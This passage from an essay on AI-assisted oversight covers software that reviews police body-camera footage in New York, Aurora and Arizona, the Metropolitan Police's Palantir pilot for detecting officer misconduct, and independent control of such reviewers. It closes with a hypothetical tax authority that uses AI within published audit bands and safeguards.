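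### AI that monitors officials

The safeguards described so far depend on officials following them. The rule of law binds officials too, and most reasons for leniency are weaker for them than for citizens. A police officer on duty uses power that the public has given her, under rules she has trained to follow. Her department may also already have video of violations that no one has noticed, because body cameras record far more than supervisors can watch.

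In 2013, a federal judge ruled that New York police had been stopping people unconstitutionally, and the court appointed a monitor. Stanford Law School's *What Can AI Tell Us About NYPD Street Stops?* (2026) describes a study that transcribed body-camera audio and used software to look for signs of illegal stops and searches. Police need reasonable suspicion to stop someone, but not to have a casual conversation. The software distinguished stops from lower-level encounters with 72 to 91 per cent accuracy, according to University of Michigan's *What can AI tell us about NYPD street stops?* The researchers also examined nearly 1,800 encounters from 2023 in which officers asked for consent to a search. Consent is valid only if the person gives it freely.

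Software with this accuracy can help people decide which recordings to watch, but it can't prove that an officer broke the law. Suppose officers have labeled 10,000 recordings as casual conversations, and 1,000 of them were really stops. Software that classifies 80 per cent of each kind correctly would flag 800 of the stops and 1,800 of the conversations. A reviewer who watched those 2,600 recordings would find 800 mislabeled stops, compared with about 260 in a random sample of the same size.

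Monitoring can also change how officers behave. *Improving police behavior through artificial intelligence* (2026) reports randomized trials at two large American agencies. NHPR's *Human reviewers can't keep up with police bodycam videos* (2024) identifies them as the police in Aurora, Colorado, and the sheriff's office in Richland County, South Carolina, both of which used software from the company Truleo. Unprofessional conduct fell significantly in the department that was already under a legally binding reform agreement, while highly professional interactions increased in the other, which had no such outside oversight.

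A six-month trial in two Arizona departments was less conclusive. *AI, body‐worn cameras, and a potential civilizing effect for officers* found slightly better ratings among monitored officers, but the difference could have been due to chance. Use of force fell significantly in one department. The ratings came from Truleo's own software, and an officer can be polite while carrying out an illegal search. The New York study measures more directly whether officers obey the law.

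London's Metropolitan Police have used AI to find misconduct by their own staff. In a 2026 pilot, software from Palantir combined data that the force already held, such as shift records and absences. The force listed the results of one week's work with the pilot and other tools:

| Suspected misconduct | What the force did |
|---|---|
| Serious corruption and crime, including sexual assault and fraud | Arrested two officers and suspended two others |
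| Manipulating the shift system for personal gain | Assessed 98 officers for misconduct and sent about 500 others prevention notices |
| Breaking the rules on working from home | Assessed 42 senior officers for misconduct |
| Not declaring membership of the Freemasons | Investigated 12 officers and sent 30 others notices over uncorroborated suspicions |

The force sees this as a way to step in earlier and treat staff more consistently. But managers can use a tool that helps catch corrupt officers to check who came to the office, and senior officers still decide who faces an investigation and who gets a notice. The Police Federation, which represents officers, called the system "automated suspicion" and warned that it could misread officers' data, according to OECD's *Metropolitan Police Use Palantir AI to Flag Officer Misconduct Raises Rights Concerns* (2026). Officers should expect close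 monitoring of how they use their powers, but the same limits on reuse should protect their private lives.

Tools for monitoring officials could also be used to monitor the public. LBC reports that the Metropolitan Police are exploring similar software for crime data and high-risk offenders. Body cameras record people in their homes, often during a crisis. Software that checks this footage for police misconduct could also detect cannabis on a victim's kitchen table, unless the one-way rule forbids it.

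Public spending is easier to monitor because it involves fewer private details. For years, Brazil's federal auditors have used a program called Alice to read new government tenders and alert them to possible irregularities. AI could also check officers' searches of surveillance databases. It could compare the reason an officer gives with the case file, and flag anyone who keeps looking up the same car without an open case. This might catch officers who track former partners, without watching the public more closely.

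### Who controls the reviewer?

A safeguard is weak if the people it monitors can cancel it. In Aurora, insults, threats and other unprofessional language fell by 57 per cent among 220 officers during six months of AI review of body-camera footage. The Denver Post's *Aurora police ended AI review of body cameras* reports that the city nevertheless let its $250,000 contract with Truleo lapse. The city may have had good reasons. New York's police could not call off the body-camera study on their own, because a court was overseeing the department.

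The Metropolitan Police chose the data for their pilot and announced the results themselves. All 43 police forces in England and Wales agreed in 2023 to publish details of the algorithms they use, but a campaigner told the London Assembly in December 2026 that very few do (Jaffer, 2026, *Low public trust in Met police AI as Palantir returns*). The mayor's office had blocked a separate £50 million deal for Palantir to automate the analysis of intelligence in criminal investigations. Palantir challenged the decision, arguing that the office had wrongly considered the company's "values and ethics" (Reuters, 2026, *Palantir says UK police contract wrongly blocked over perceived ‘values’*). It dropped the case in October. A supplier's values may matter, but even a trusted supplier would be working for the police force it was monitoring.

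*Putting Police Body-Worn Camera Footage to Work*, a civil liberties evaluation of Truleo, recommends independent testing, democratic authorization and continuing transparency. An outside body, such as a court monitor or a legislature's auditor, should also control the contract and the budget. The plan to cut the housing agency's inspector general by more than 60 per cent shows why the budget matters. No single reviewer is completely safe from political pressure, so several should have access. The law professor Andrew Ferguson has suggested that defense lawyers use police data to uncover unlawful practices. They have a strong reason to keep looking because what they find could help their clients, and the police can't fire them.

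### The safeguards applied to tax

Suppose the invented country's tax authority uses AI to compare all ten million returns with records from employers, banks and online marketplaces. Legislators allow it to read those records but not people's messages, locations or purchases. It finds a million returns that seem to understate the tax due.

| Apparent underpayment | Returns | What the authority does |
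|---|---|---|
| Less than $500 | 700,000 | Sends a correction that the taxpayer can accept or dispute, without a penalty |
| $500 to $20,000 | 290,000 | Sends a correction to everyone and audits 29,000 people chosen by lot |
| More than $20,000 | 10,000 | Investigates every case |

An authority can prevent many of these errors by showing people the information it has about them before they file, so they can correct its mistakes as well as their own. Denmark, for example, sends most taxpayers a return that already contains the figures it has received. The economist Henrik Kleven and his colleagues reported in 2011 that Danes rarely misstated income that someone else had already reported, but often understated income that only they knew about.

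Staff normally see nothing about the nine million returns in which the system finds no discrepancy. Each correction comes with an explanation of its figures, and if someone doesn't reply, an official reviews the case instead of assuming guilt. Penalties are lower than before because the chance of detection is higher. The police and immigration officers can't use the records unless a judge finds evidence of a much more serious crime.

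The authority publishes the bands in the table before the software runs. It also tests them on returns from earlier years, because the simulated IRS audits showed that the choice of target can reverse a racial gap. Everyone in the middle band has a one-in-ten chance of an audit, but two people who each hid $5,000 may still be treated differently. Some people will have been paid in cash and left no record, so the authority audits another 5,000 people at random from the nine million.

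Parliament's auditor, who doesn't answer to the finance minister, receives a log of every tax return that staff open. If the minister's 1,000 critics pay their taxes like everyone else, about four of them would be expected to face an audit or investigation. The auditor can check for targeting without knowing who the critics are, by asking why staff opened any return that the rules had not selected.

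The top band is the hardest to protect. An official must decide whether someone who underpaid by $50,000 meant to cheat, and he could easily call a friend's fraud an honest mistake. Published criteria and a comparison with similar cases would make this riskier for him, but the comparison would not reveal a single well-disguised favor. The auditor could also lose her independence if the governing party chose her successor. Letting taxpayers see who has opened their files would add millions of reviewers. Estonia already shows people online which agencies have looked at their data, and this covers much of what the state holds about them.
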